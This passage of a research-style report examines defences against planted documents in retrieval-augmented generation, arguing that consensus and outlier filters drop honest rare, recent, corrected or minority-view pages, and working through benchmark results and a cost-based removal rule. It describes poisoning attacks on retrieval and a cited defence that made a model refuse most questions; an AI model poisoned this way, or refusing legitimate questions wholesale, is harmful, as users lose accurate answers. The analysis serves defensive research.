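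The false removal rate would not reveal the problem. Outdated pages are honest documents too, so removing them also counts as a false removal. The rate is therefore four in nine, or 44%, in both week four and week five, even though the system gives the wrong answer in week four and the right one in week five.

During the delay, a certificate like RobustRAG's can protect the outdated answer. The old answer leads by seven votes in week one, five in week two and three in week three, so two added pages could not overturn it in any of those weeks. The new answer gets the same protection in week six.

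RobustRAG's threshold for short answers is lower. With nine pages that all give an answer, a keyword needs 1.8 votes, so the new fact survives from week two. The model then has to choose between the old fact and the new one until week eight, when only one page still supports the old fact and the filter removes it.

The weekly update is the least realistic part of the model. Publishers correct some pages within the hour and never touch others, such as archived news stories that were accurate when published. Suppose instead that each page still showing the old fact has a one-in-nine chance of being corrected every week. On average, more than half of the pages then have the new fact by week six. If four pages in ten never change, the new fact doesn't reach a majority until week 16, and if half or more never change, it never does.

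The model also assumes that the same nine pages come back every week. In practice, a search may find new articles about the change and push old pages out of the retrieved set, which shortens the delay. A major event such as the OpenAI dismissal produces dozens of new articles within a day, but a small change to a software library or a local regulation may produce only one, and the delay could then be much longer than in the table.

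Facts can also change back. Altman returned within two weeks, and by then the table would have only two pages naming his replacement. The vote would therefore have named Altman throughout, which would have been wrong while he was out of the post and right again afterwards.

The best defence of the delay is that many new claims are false. If a false report reaches four of the nine pages and is then disproved, the majority answer never changes, whereas a system that follows the newest page would have repeated the report. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake press release of September 2021 about Walmart and the cryptocurrency litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story, and a reader who waited for Walmart's own statement would have lost nothing. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly an answer is needed and how often new claims about that subject turn out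 to be true, but a fixed majority rule takes neither into account.

### New pages that stay unseen

In the nine-page model, each corrected page keeps the place it had in the search results, but an entirely new page must rank high enough to appear there before any vote can count it. Researchers studied this problem on the web long before RAG, when search engines ranked pages largely by the number and importance of links to them.

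Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages. The most popular fifth of the pages received more than 70% of the new links, and the least popular 60% received almost none. That pattern does not show that search engines caused the difference, because popular pages may attract links without search engines, so Cho and Roy also compared two theoretical webs.

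In one, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity. In the other, they find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. Data from a search engine's logs suggested that clicks fall with the power 3/2 of a page's position, so the fourth result gets an eighth of the clicks of the first. Position in turn depended on popularity to the power −3/2. Combining the two gives:

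visits ∝ popularity^(9/4)

With search engines, a page that 90% of people like gets about 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like, compared with 9 times as many without them. Cho and Roy modeled a new page that every visitor likes but only one person in 100 million knows about at the start. It became popular after about 25 units of time without search engines and after 1,650 with them, or 66 times as long.

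The figure of 66 depends on Cho and Roy's assumption that there is one search engine, which always returns the same pages in the same order. They concede that this may be unrealistic because real results depend on the query. Santo Fortunato and colleagues disputed their conclusion the next year in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*. They analysed web traffic and concluded that search engines increase visits to less popular sites, as Dumé (2005) reported in *Search engines are not unfair*. A plausible reason is that people search for many different things, and an obscure page can come first for a specific query. Old pages are therefore more likely to become entrenched for broad questions with many competing pages than for a question about one boiler's fault code.

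The effect matters most in RAG systems that send questions to a web search engine. An embedding search over a company's own files ignores popularity, so it ranks new and old files only by their similarity to the question. Even there, though, some filters take rank or reputation into account, as ReliabilityRAG does in its sampling and Mohanty and colleagues do in their trust score.

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed randomly giving some places in search results to new pages. They wanted to counter what they call entrenchment, in which new pages rank low because they get few visits, and the low rank keeps them from getting more. To test a simple version, they built a site of several thousand jokes and quotations, which 962 volunteers visited over 45 days. One group saw entries ranked strictly by popularity, while the other saw new entries inserted just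 below position 20. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group because good new jokes had a chance to rise.

Too many untested pages would make the results worse, since most new pages are not very good. In simulations, Pandey and colleagues found that filling about 10% of the result positions with pages nobody had visited yet gave most of the benefit. They suggested keeping these pages out of the first position, because people often expect a particular page there.

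If each place in a retrieved set of ten had a 10% chance of going to a new page, the model would receive at least one new page about 65% of the time. A consensus test run afterwards would still remove that page whenever it contradicted the other nine. Visitors who read the jokes could tell at once whether each one was funny, and their votes moved it up or down. But people usually ask a RAG system a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell it which new page is a correction and which one was planted.

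## Minority views, and whether filtering entrenches the majority

A correction usually starts as a minority answer and spreads until most pages repeat it, after which a majority vote favours it. Other answers stay in the minority for decades, or permanently. A consensus test drops both kinds while they are in the minority, but what the user loses depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

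Suppose a search returns ten pages, and nine of them give the same answer.

A page that gives a different answer from the majority may also be right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" The answer is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a computer scientist with the same name. If nine of ten pages are about the player, a consensus test may drop the page about the scientist, although the pages don't contradict each other. A good system gives both years and explains which man each belongs to.

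Other questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, have no correct answer for the pages to agree on. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) compare asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence about the tax rate reduces the uncertainty until one answer remains, while more evidence about the owners' views gives a more accurate picture of how they vary, which is what the answer should describe. A good system sets out the main positions and the reasons for each. If it also says how common each position is, the figures should come from a survey, because a count of web pages mostly measures how much people have written.

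A minority of experts may also turn out to be right. In 1954, the American physician E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, and the bacterial theory of ulcers lost most of its support until Marshall and Warren revived it. In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. A system answering questions in 1985 couldn't have known how the dispute would end. It should have given acid as the accepted cause, then added that two Australian researchers had found bacteria in most of the ulcer patients they examined, and that trials of antibiotics could test their theory.

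Finally, the tenth page may claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. The consensus test gives the right result in this case. The system should answer that the landings were real and describe the evidence, without presenting the hoax claim as one of two reasonable views.

The vote is nine to one in all four cases, so a system cannot tell them apart by counting. It would also have to work out whether the answers are compatible, whether evidence could settle the question, and how good the minority's evidence is.

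In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators sorted 458 questions by the kind of disagreement in their search results, and each kind had a prescribed response. The response was supposed to combine compatible answers and summarize conflicting opinions neutrally. Conflicting research was in the same category as conflicting opinions, so a dispute over laboratory results also got a neutral summary, which is a poor fit when one side has much more evidence.

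With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode gave the prescribed kind of response to 83% of questions with compatible answers, but to only 36% of those with conflicting opinions. In the failures that Cattan and colleagues examined, models presented a single view or strongly favoured one. When Gemini first had to identify the kind of disagreement, its score on questions with conflicting opinions rose to 73%. Its score on questions with no disagreement fell from 78% to 75%, and the typical error there was to hedge about a settled answer. The best model identified the kind of disagreement correctly only 65% of the time.

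### Two right answers with unequal support

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called RAMDocs to test whether a system can keep several correct answers while rejecting false ones. It contains 500 ambiguous questions like the one about Michael Jordan. Each question has one to three correct answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two irrelevant documents and up to two that give a false answer, which Wang and colleagues created by replacing the correct name or date with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

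Their own method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the language model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers, then writes a joint answer and explains it. The agents read both and can keep or change their own answers. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. RobustRAG also starts by reading each document separately, but it then counts keywords. In MADAM-RAG, an answer supported by only one document can survive if the aggregator explains that it concerns a different person.

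The comparison included a standard system that puts all the documents into one prompt, and Astute RAG, the closest of the tested methods to a consensus test. Like TrustRAG's second stage, Astute RAG groups the retrieved documents with text the model writes from memory. It then compares the groups, partly by how many sources support each. Wang and colleagues also ran all three systems on AmbigDocs, the older collection of ambiguous questions from which they built RAMDocs. It contains no false documents. The table gives the percentage of fully correct responses:

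| Model and dataset | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AmbigDocs | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, AmbigDocs | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, AmbigDocs | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, RAMDocs | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, RAMDocs | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, RAMDocs | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG did worse than the single prompt in five of the six rows, including all three on AmbigDocs, where there was nothing false to remove. Its final instruction asked for all correct answers, so the loss probably happened while it was grouping and comparing the documents.

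Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of unequal support alone, using 200 questions with two correct answers each and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the second answer gained supporting documents, both baselines became less accurate, and the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the baselines favoured the better-supported answer and left out the other. The score doesn't record which answer was missing, but this is the most natural explanation. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less, because the agent with the lone document could defend its answer without competing against other documents in the same prompt.

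Debate gave less protection when false documents were added. In another test of 200 questions, each question had two correct answers, supported by one document each, and a false answer supported by one to three documents. Both baselines' scores fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed higher. Like a filter, its aggregator made the answers more precise but tended to leave out slightly more of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a false answer more harmful than a missing one.

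Other research on debate is less encouraging. When most agents start with a wrong answer, the agents that were correct can switch to it during the discussion. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) calls this effect majority dominance and tries to reduce it by weighting agents according to confidence. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that majority voting accounts for much of the benefit of debate.

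*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases from six systems in which several agents discuss a medical question. In 5.11% of all cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The rate must be higher among cases that had a correct minority view, because the total includes cases without one. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of returning to the evidence.

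### How models weigh contested sources without a filter

Even without a filter, a minority view does not get an equal chance. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on contested subjects, with about nine documents per question and nearly equal numbers on each side overall. Four models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of the questions. But the documents changed the models' answers on only 10% to 22% of the questions, so the models would probably have given many of the same majority answers without them.

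Naphade also gave the models only documents that opposed their initial answers. Different documents reversed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77%, even though the paraphrases added no evidence.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of repetition separately from the number of sources. The researchers gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and labelled each fact with an invented source. Most models preferred government sources and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But when two social media accounts gave the same fact in two separate tables, every model preferred their version to the government's. When both accounts' names appeared above a single table, the models again preferred the government's version, although the number of sources was the same.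 Printing one account's table twice had almost as large an effect as adding a second account.

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text. This puts a minority view at a disadvantage when publishers copy the majority view from one another, even without a filter that counts copies.

Preferring official sources would reduce this problem, but it could silence other minorities. Schuster and colleagues warn that people in marginalised groups can be more credible than the institutions that contradict them. This preference also seems to depend on clear source labels. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites research with real documents in which models relied mostly on a document's relevance to the question and largely ignored its source.

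Asking a model to be balanced helps little. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested subjects and asked for a short report on each. It then measured the share of claims in the reports that some pages supported and others contradicted. With no instruction about disagreement, the share was 51% to 54%. Asking the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered it by only one or two points, and more detailed rules raised it to 56% for one model, Qwen3 32B. The measure probably overstates the problem, because a sentence that reports both findings, such as "one study found a benefit, another found none", can count as two one-sided claims.

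### The entrenchment argument

Dropping a minority answer could also make later searches more one-sided. The argument has four steps:

- A filter hides the minority answer.
- Readers and writers who use the system see only the majority answer.
- They publish new pages that repeat it.
- The next retrieved set has a smaller share of minority pages.

RAG experiments support the claim that filters hide minority answers. A consensus test hides them by design, and Astute RAG lost valid answers in tests by Wang and colleagues. But those tests covered only questions with several correct answers, not expert dissent or questions of value. Agrawal and colleagues warn that RAG may erase minority voices, but they don't measure how often a filter does this. They cite a test in which the search found every perspective for only 40% of questions, so a minority view can be missing before any filter runs.

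Data from Google searches suggests that most people read only the AI's answer. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Americans clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one. Most readers of a one-sided summary would therefore not come across the missing view in its sources. But many of these searches were probably simple factual questions, and people may check more carefully when a subject is controversial.

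Experiments outside RAG suggest that writers repeat what an AI system tells them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. They wrote more in support of that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it. Text that models write by themselves may be narrower still. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites several works that found models reduce the range of perspectives in their training data and leave out less common ones.

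The best evidence that retrieved sets become more one-sided comes from *Spiral of Silence* (2024), a RAG simulation in which Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues repeatedly added model-written texts to a collection and searched it again. The search consistently ranked these texts above human-written ones, which gradually lost their places in the results. Chen and colleagues studied who had written the texts, so the simulation doesn't show that minority views disappear at the same rate.

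Research on training supports this. Also in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each new model learns from the previous model's output, the rarest content disappears first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this collapse does not occur if the original human data stays in the training set with the new text. Old pages also remain on the web, but that doesn't guarantee that RAG will use them. A retrieved set has a fixed number of places, so an old minority page can still be in the collection and never reach the model.

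None of these studies ran the full cycle both with and without a filter. Each step is plausible on its own, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

That size depends heavily on where new pages come from. Suppose 20 of 100 pages on a subject support the minority answer, and half of all new pages repeat the system's majority answer. If independent researchers write the other half, and a fifth of them reach the minority answer from their own evidence, then when there are 400 pages, 50 will support it. The minority share will have fallen from 20% to 12.5%, but it can never fall below 10%.

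The result is worse if the other half of the new pages simply reflects the current mix of published views. The minority share is then:

share = starting share × (growth in the number of pages)^(−*r*)

Here *r* is the fraction of new pages that repeat the system's answer. With *r* = 0.5, the minority answer's share falls to 10% once the collection has four times as many pages, and it approaches zero as the collection keeps growing. If the search picks ten pages at random, the chance that none supports the minority answer rises from 11% at the start to 35% when the share is 10%. Entrenchment is therefore a greater danger when most writers learn about a subject from other pages than when many people can check the facts themselves, such as whether a repair fixed their boiler.

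### When a community benefits from dissent

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a reason to protect some dissent even if most of it is wrong. In his model, scientists choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tests whichever treatment currently seems better, shares the results with some colleagues and updates their estimates from the results they receive.

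If every scientist sees all the results, a few unlucky early trials can persuade the whole community to abandon the better treatment. The mistake then becomes permanent, because nobody tests that treatment any more. If scientists have fewer connections, some don't hear about the unlucky trials and keep testing the treatment. In Zollman's simulations, less connected communities took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. He used Palmer's ulcer study as a real example of a misleading result that became widely known and discouraged further work.

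A RAG system that gives every researcher the same majority answer could have a similar effect. It may be worse in one respect, because a filter can remove a result completely, while Zollman's scientists still see their colleagues' unfavourable results.

But the diversity has to be temporary. When Zollman also gave the scientists very strong initial beliefs, the less connected communities did worse because they stayed divided for too long. In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when there are few scientists, experiments are small or the treatments are nearly equally effective.

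The benefit of showing dissent also comes from people who run new tests, so a system that helps scientists review literature has good reason to show dissenting studies. Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat an ulcer won't run a trial, and could be harmed by following a dissenting study that is wrong.

### False balance and due weight

In 1987 the biologist Peter Duesberg, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. His claim was false, but in 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited him onto an advisory panel on AIDS. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because the government failed to provide antiretroviral drugs promptly. A rule that treated every credentialed dissenter's view as equal to the majority's would have helped Duesberg as much as it would have helped Marshall and Warren, whose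 findings were correct.

Giving two views equal space can mislead people even when they know how many experts hold each one. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts. A system that always quoted one page from the majority and one from the minority could therefore make a settled question look open.

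Wikipedia's rule on due weight says articles should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. A significant minority view gets some space, and editors should be able to name prominent people who hold it. A view held by a tiny minority generally doesn't belong in an article on the main subject, even if it is true. By this rule, Wikipedia would probably have left out the bacterial theory of ulcers in its first years and included it once other researchers took it seriously. The rule that causes this delay also keeps out the much larger number of theories that never gain support.

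Wikipedia's rule is a serious argument for consensus filters, because users of a general reference service usually need the best-supported answer. But Wikipedia's editors weigh reliable sources, while most consensus tests count every retrieved page. The rule also allows a paragraph on a significant minority view, whereas a consensus test usually keeps or drops the whole page.

Judging reliability is harder to automate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure they used treats a conspiracy website and an authoritative reference as equal sources. It can therefore give a report a higher score for hedging on a settled question. When they had a model rate how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

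One example concerns chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum is illegal but chewing it is not. A model first answered correctly. After receiving feedback about conflicts among its sources, it switched to the wrong answer, citing several seemingly authoritative pages that stated chewing gum is illegal. The accurate pages were in the minority, so counting pages and judging them by how official they looked would both have failed.

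## Measuring the loss and weighing it against protection

Most published tests suggest that filters reduce accuracy only slightly when no documents have been planted. Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel, Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG, Shen and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG, and Choudhary and colleagues tested both their Attention-Variance Filter and the keyword version of RobustRAG. Each team tested three language models on two or three sets of short-answer or multiple-choice questions, with and without the filter. The table shows each team's average results and the range of changes.

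| Filter | Correct without it | Correct with it | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGSentinel | 75.9% | 69.9% | −15 to 0 |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage alone | 76.6% | 73.8% | −6 to +2 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 76.6% | 80.8% | 0 to +11 |
| Attention-Variance Filter | 67.9% | 62.4% | −8 to −4 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 67.9% | 57.8% | −23 to −1 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 64.4% | 67.0% | −1 to +6 |

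RobustRAG lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average. Two of the other filters raised it, and the rest lowered it by six points or less. Most operators under regular attack would accept a loss of that size.

The improvements may have little to do with removing suspicious documents. TrustRAG's second stage adds information the model learned in training. Its clustering stage, which only removes documents, lowered accuracy by almost three points. ReliabilityRAG discards pages that don't answer the question before it checks for contradictions, and removing that irrelevant text may itself prevent errors.

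Individual results vary far more than the averages. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, Quan and colleagues reported that Mistral-7B answered 82% of questions correctly with and without their filter, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86% to 72% with the filter. Results for the same filter also differ between teams. Using GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG cut accuracy from 76% to 45%, while Choudhary and colleagues found almost no change, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

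The loss also depends on the length of the answer. Shen and colleagues had a model grade generated biographies out of 100. ReliabilityRAG scored within one point of the undefended system with all three models, while RobustRAG scored 14 to 20 points lower.

### Forecasts from the news

A vote among documents can even help when there is no attack. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, asked small open models to estimate the probability of 500 events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The system searched 17.4 million news articles from 10,600 publishers and used only articles collected before the date of the forecast. They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

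Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The basic system's average score was 0.250. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each article and one made without any articles, improved the score to 0.222. Limiting the basic system to the 2,000 most frequent publishers excluded about four in five publishers but left its score almost unchanged at 0.248.

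These results are weak evidence that losing honest articles is harmless, because the articles were making the forecasts worse. The same model scored 0.159 without articles, and a constant forecast of 15%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.127. The average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five, whether or not the events were likely. Anything that weakened the articles' influence could therefore improve the score, so a test like this can't measure the harm from losing a useful article.

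Lu and Zhang also compared two filters that used a model to rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The looser filter kept up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, and the stricter one kept up to five rated 5 or higher. In the stricter version, the forecasting model also had instructions to consider how often such events happen. Without an attack, this version scored 0.184, although the extra instructions may explain part of the improvement.

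When Lu and Zhang planted five articles per question, they took 4.1 of the ten places under the looser filter and 3.7 of the five under the stricter one. Tightening the filter therefore removed less than half a planted article per question but cut the space for honest articles from about six places to about one. The planted articles had an average relevance of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for the honest ones, because they were written for the question.

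### What an average can hide

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 20 of them each depend on a single unusual page. Without a filter, the system correctly answers 14 of those 20 and 735 of the other 980. A filter removes most of the unusual pages, so the system correctly answers only 2 of the 20. It also removes some irrelevant pages, which raises the number of correct answers among the other 980 to 755.

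accuracy without the filter = (14 + 735) / 1,000 = 74.9%

accuracy with the filter = (2 + 755) / 1,000 = 75.7%

The average rises by almost one point while accuracy on the rare questions falls from 70% to 10%. Even if the other questions had not improved, the average would have fallen by only 1.2 points, or about one question in a test of 100.

The usual benchmarks probably contain few questions that depend on rare, new or minority-view sources. Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia, HotpotQA combines facts from Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO pairs Bing questions with web passages. All three were released between 2016 and 2019, and most of their questions have settled answers that many pages repeat. Current models can often answer them from memory, so filtering out a document may not change the answer. Shen et al. and Choudhary et al. also used RealtimeQA, which is based on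 news quizzes, but quizzes favour widely reported events.

*CleanBase* (2026), which proposes a filter for whole collections, cites this kind of repetition as the reason its accuracy hardly fell. This explanation, like the similar argument by Choudhary and colleagues, does not apply to the boiler manual.

A filter can remove many honest documents without a visible change in accuracy. Kumar and Sahaym measured their highest false removal rate, 42%, for ReliabilityRAG's contradiction test. Shen and colleagues, using other collections, found that accuracy stayed level or rose. Most of the lost documents may well have been redundant, but accuracy alone can't show which ones were not.

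Some clean tests contain no documents the filter would remove. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis about a system that answers questions on building rules, describes a filter that favours documents on an approved list. Every document in its clean benchmark was on the list and received the same bonus, so the bonus could not change their order. The thesis acknowledges that the test was therefore bound to show no measurable loss. A variant that calculated its outlier score differently lost 32 points.

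The thesis also tested a genuine amendment to the rules that was missing from the list. Of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, the system answered 17 correctly when the filter treated it as unlisted and 16 when it was listed. The thesis calls the reason for this result "no comfort". Questions that a system answers equally well whether or not a document is listed can't measure the loss from filtering it.

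Another defence in the thesis made the model refuse most questions, which lowered clean accuracy by 58 to 74 points. Researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so this defence would look excellent if they reported only the attack success rate. According to the thesis, researchers did not report the share of refusals alongside that rate for any of the defences it reviews.

### A test that would show the loss

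A better test would report results separately for the kinds of document that filters tend to remove:

- Rare: only one document in the collection contains the answer.
- Recent: the event happened after the model's training ended, and few reports of it exist yet.
- Corrected: the collection holds one current document and several superseded ones.
- Contested: good sources support more than one answer, and a correct response includes all of them.

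A fifth group of well-documented, settled facts would serve as a comparison. For every question, the researchers would need to know in advance which documents contain the answer. They could then measure how often the filter removes those documents and how often it removes honest documents overall in each group. The two rates could differ greatly, since a filter might remove 5% of all honest documents but 60% of those that contain rare answers.

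The researchers would run the system on an unmodified collection twice without the filter and once with it. The second unfiltered run measures how much the results vary by chance, as the plain re-runs by Zhang and Stadie did. When Lu and Zhang repeated their basic system's forecasts, changing only the random seed, 12% of the forecasts crossed the 50% mark.

A small test can miss a substantial loss by chance. Suppose 12 of 100 answers change between identical runs, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The difference in accuracy between the runs then has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5 percentage points, so a filter that lowered accuracy by five points could appear to cause no loss. With 400 questions in each group, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 points.

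Repeating the runs with planted documents would show how much the filter protects each group. The researchers should also count refusals separately from right and wrong answers.

Researchers could draw much of the material for such a test from existing work: the Wikipedia facts from Calderon and colleagues, the official reversals from Ahmed and colleagues, the news archives from Zhang and Stadie, and the ambiguous questions from Wang and colleagues. But the Wikipedia facts and the reversals would need full document collections to search, and researchers would have to check which of the facts appear in only one document.

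### A hundred planted documents in a million

The false removal rate needs to be very low when planted documents are rare. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 100 planted ones. A filter that catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly removes 1% of honest ones would remove 99 planted documents and 9,999 honest ones, so about one in a hundred removed documents would be planted.

The same filter looks far better in a typical benchmark. If researchers ask 100 questions and plant one document in each retrieved set of ten, the filter screens 100 planted documents and 900 honest ones.

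| | Whole collection | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted documents | 100 | 100 |
| Planted documents removed | 99 | 99 |
| Honest documents removed | 9,999 | 9 |
| Planted share of removed documents | 1% | 92% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because one in 10,000 documents is planted in the larger collection, compared with one in ten in the benchmark. The false removal rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the documents removed from the larger collection to be planted.

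Filtering after the search does not necessarily solve this problem. Planted documents are concentrated in the results for attacked questions, but most questions may not be under attack. If attackers target one question in 1,000 and plant one of the ten documents retrieved for it, one retrieved document in 10,000 is planted, the same rate as in the collection. However, a mistake after the search affects only one answer, while a document deleted from the collection is missing for every later question.

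Real false removal rates are often higher than 1%. *CleanBase* reports an average below 2% and acknowledges that this can still mean many misclassified documents in a very large collection. At exactly 2%, a filter would remove about 20,000 honest documents from the collection of a million. Kumar and Sahaym set a filter called DRS to remove 1% of honest documents, but it removed 10.3% on their test collections. At that rate, it would remove about 103,000 from the same collection of a million.

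### When to remove a document

Whether to remove a suspicious document depends on how much damage each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that somebody planted the document, *H* the harm if a planted document stays, and *V* the value lost if the filter removes an honest one.

expected harm from keeping it = *p* × *H*

expected loss from removing it = (1 − *p*) × *V*

Removing the document is better when the first number is larger:

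*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If a planted document does 20 times as much harm as an honest one is worth (*H* = 20*V*), the cut-off is a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being planted. The filter should then remove even a document that is about 95% likely to be honest. Charles Elkan set out this kind of rule for classifiers in 2001. Kumar and Sahaym apply it to planted documents and report that none of the defences they surveyed sets its cut-off according to the harm involved.

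In the collection of a million documents, however, a flagged document has only a 1% chance of being planted. That is below 4.8%, so the operator should keep it. Removing every flagged document would be worthwhile only if the harm done by a planted document were more than about 100 times the value of an honest one.

*V* also varies between documents. Suppose *H* is 10, and *V* is 1 for the only source of an answer and 0.05 for one of many pages that repeat it. The cut-off is then 9.1% for the only source and 0.5% for the repeated page, so the only source should be harder to remove. Most outlier and consensus tests favour the repeated page instead. Filters that remove near-identical documents do less harm by this measure, as long as they leave at least one copy.

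The rule requires a probability, but most filters produce only a distance or a vote count. Even a filter trained to give probabilities can be badly wrong about unfamiliar planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym built one that missed none of the planted medical texts at first, but missed 98.6% after they changed the texts' length. The cut-off failed, although the filter still usually ranked planted texts as more suspicious than honest ones. A cut-off based on harm changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test settings.

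An operator can also weigh a whole filter without knowing the probability for each document. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and collection in the tests by Quan and colleagues, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy by 6 points when there was no attack. With one planted document in ten, it raised accuracy from 50% to 67%. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the filter pays off only when enough questions are under attack:

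share of questions under attack > 6 / (6 + 17) = 26%

But an answer chosen by an attacker may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. The filter reduced the share of attacker-chosen answers from 43% to 6%. If each one does 20 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the filter does more good than harm once about 0.8% of questions are under attack. Like the accuracy figures, this calculation treats all correct answers as equally valuable, so it misses any extra harm from losing answers that depend on rare documents.

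### A medical, a news and a company system

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works in three settings, except for the news filter's rates, which Zhang and Stadie measured. Their filter caught 99.7% of invented articles and removed 34% of genuine passages. The assumed filter for the medical and company systems catches 99% of planted documents and removes 1% of honest ones.

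| | Medical | News | Company manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted share of documents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that a flagged document is planted | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Cut-off for a page that others repeat | 0.5% (*H* = 200*V*) | 2.0% (*H* = 50*V*) | 1.0% (*H* = 100*V*) |
| Cut-off for the only source | 33% (*H* = 2*V*) | 17% (*H* = 5*V*) | 17% (*H* = 5*V*) |

In the medical system, a planted page about drug doses could injure someone, but so could removing the only page that withdraws an old treatment, because the system would go on recommending it. Higher stakes don't necessarily justify a stricter filter, because they raise both *H* and *V*, and the cut-off depends only on the ratio between them. With these numbers, the operator should remove a flagged page that repeats widely available advice and keep one that is the only source of a new recommendation.

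The news system faces more planted documents because anyone can publish on the web, but its filter also makes many more mistakes. The operator should remove a flagged article that repeats a widely reported story but keep a flagged exclusive. If every article had the same value and *H* were 20*V*, the filter would be worth using only when more than about one passage in 60 was planted. The 47% loss that Zhang and Stadie found for additional genuine articles would raise this threshold to about one in 43. A company that trades automatically on the forecasts might set *H* much higher than a reader who wants a summary of the day's news.

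Only employees can add files to the company system, so planted documents are rare and the operator should keep both kinds of flagged page. A false manual could lead someone to order the wrong part or make an unsafe repair, and a company that thinks an unsafe repair is likely should use a higher *H*. Even if *H* were 100 times *V* for the boiler manual, the cut-off would be 1%, ten times the chance that a flagged file is planted. The operator would need other evidence to justify removing the manual, such as a record that someone uploaded it from a stolen account.

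## Ways to protect answers without deleting unusual documents

Most of the filters described so far don't use evidence about where a document came from. An operator who uses that evidence can accept an unusual document from a trustworthy source. If someone used a stolen account to upload the boiler manual, the operator has reason to distrust it, whatever its text looks like.

### Signed and approved documents

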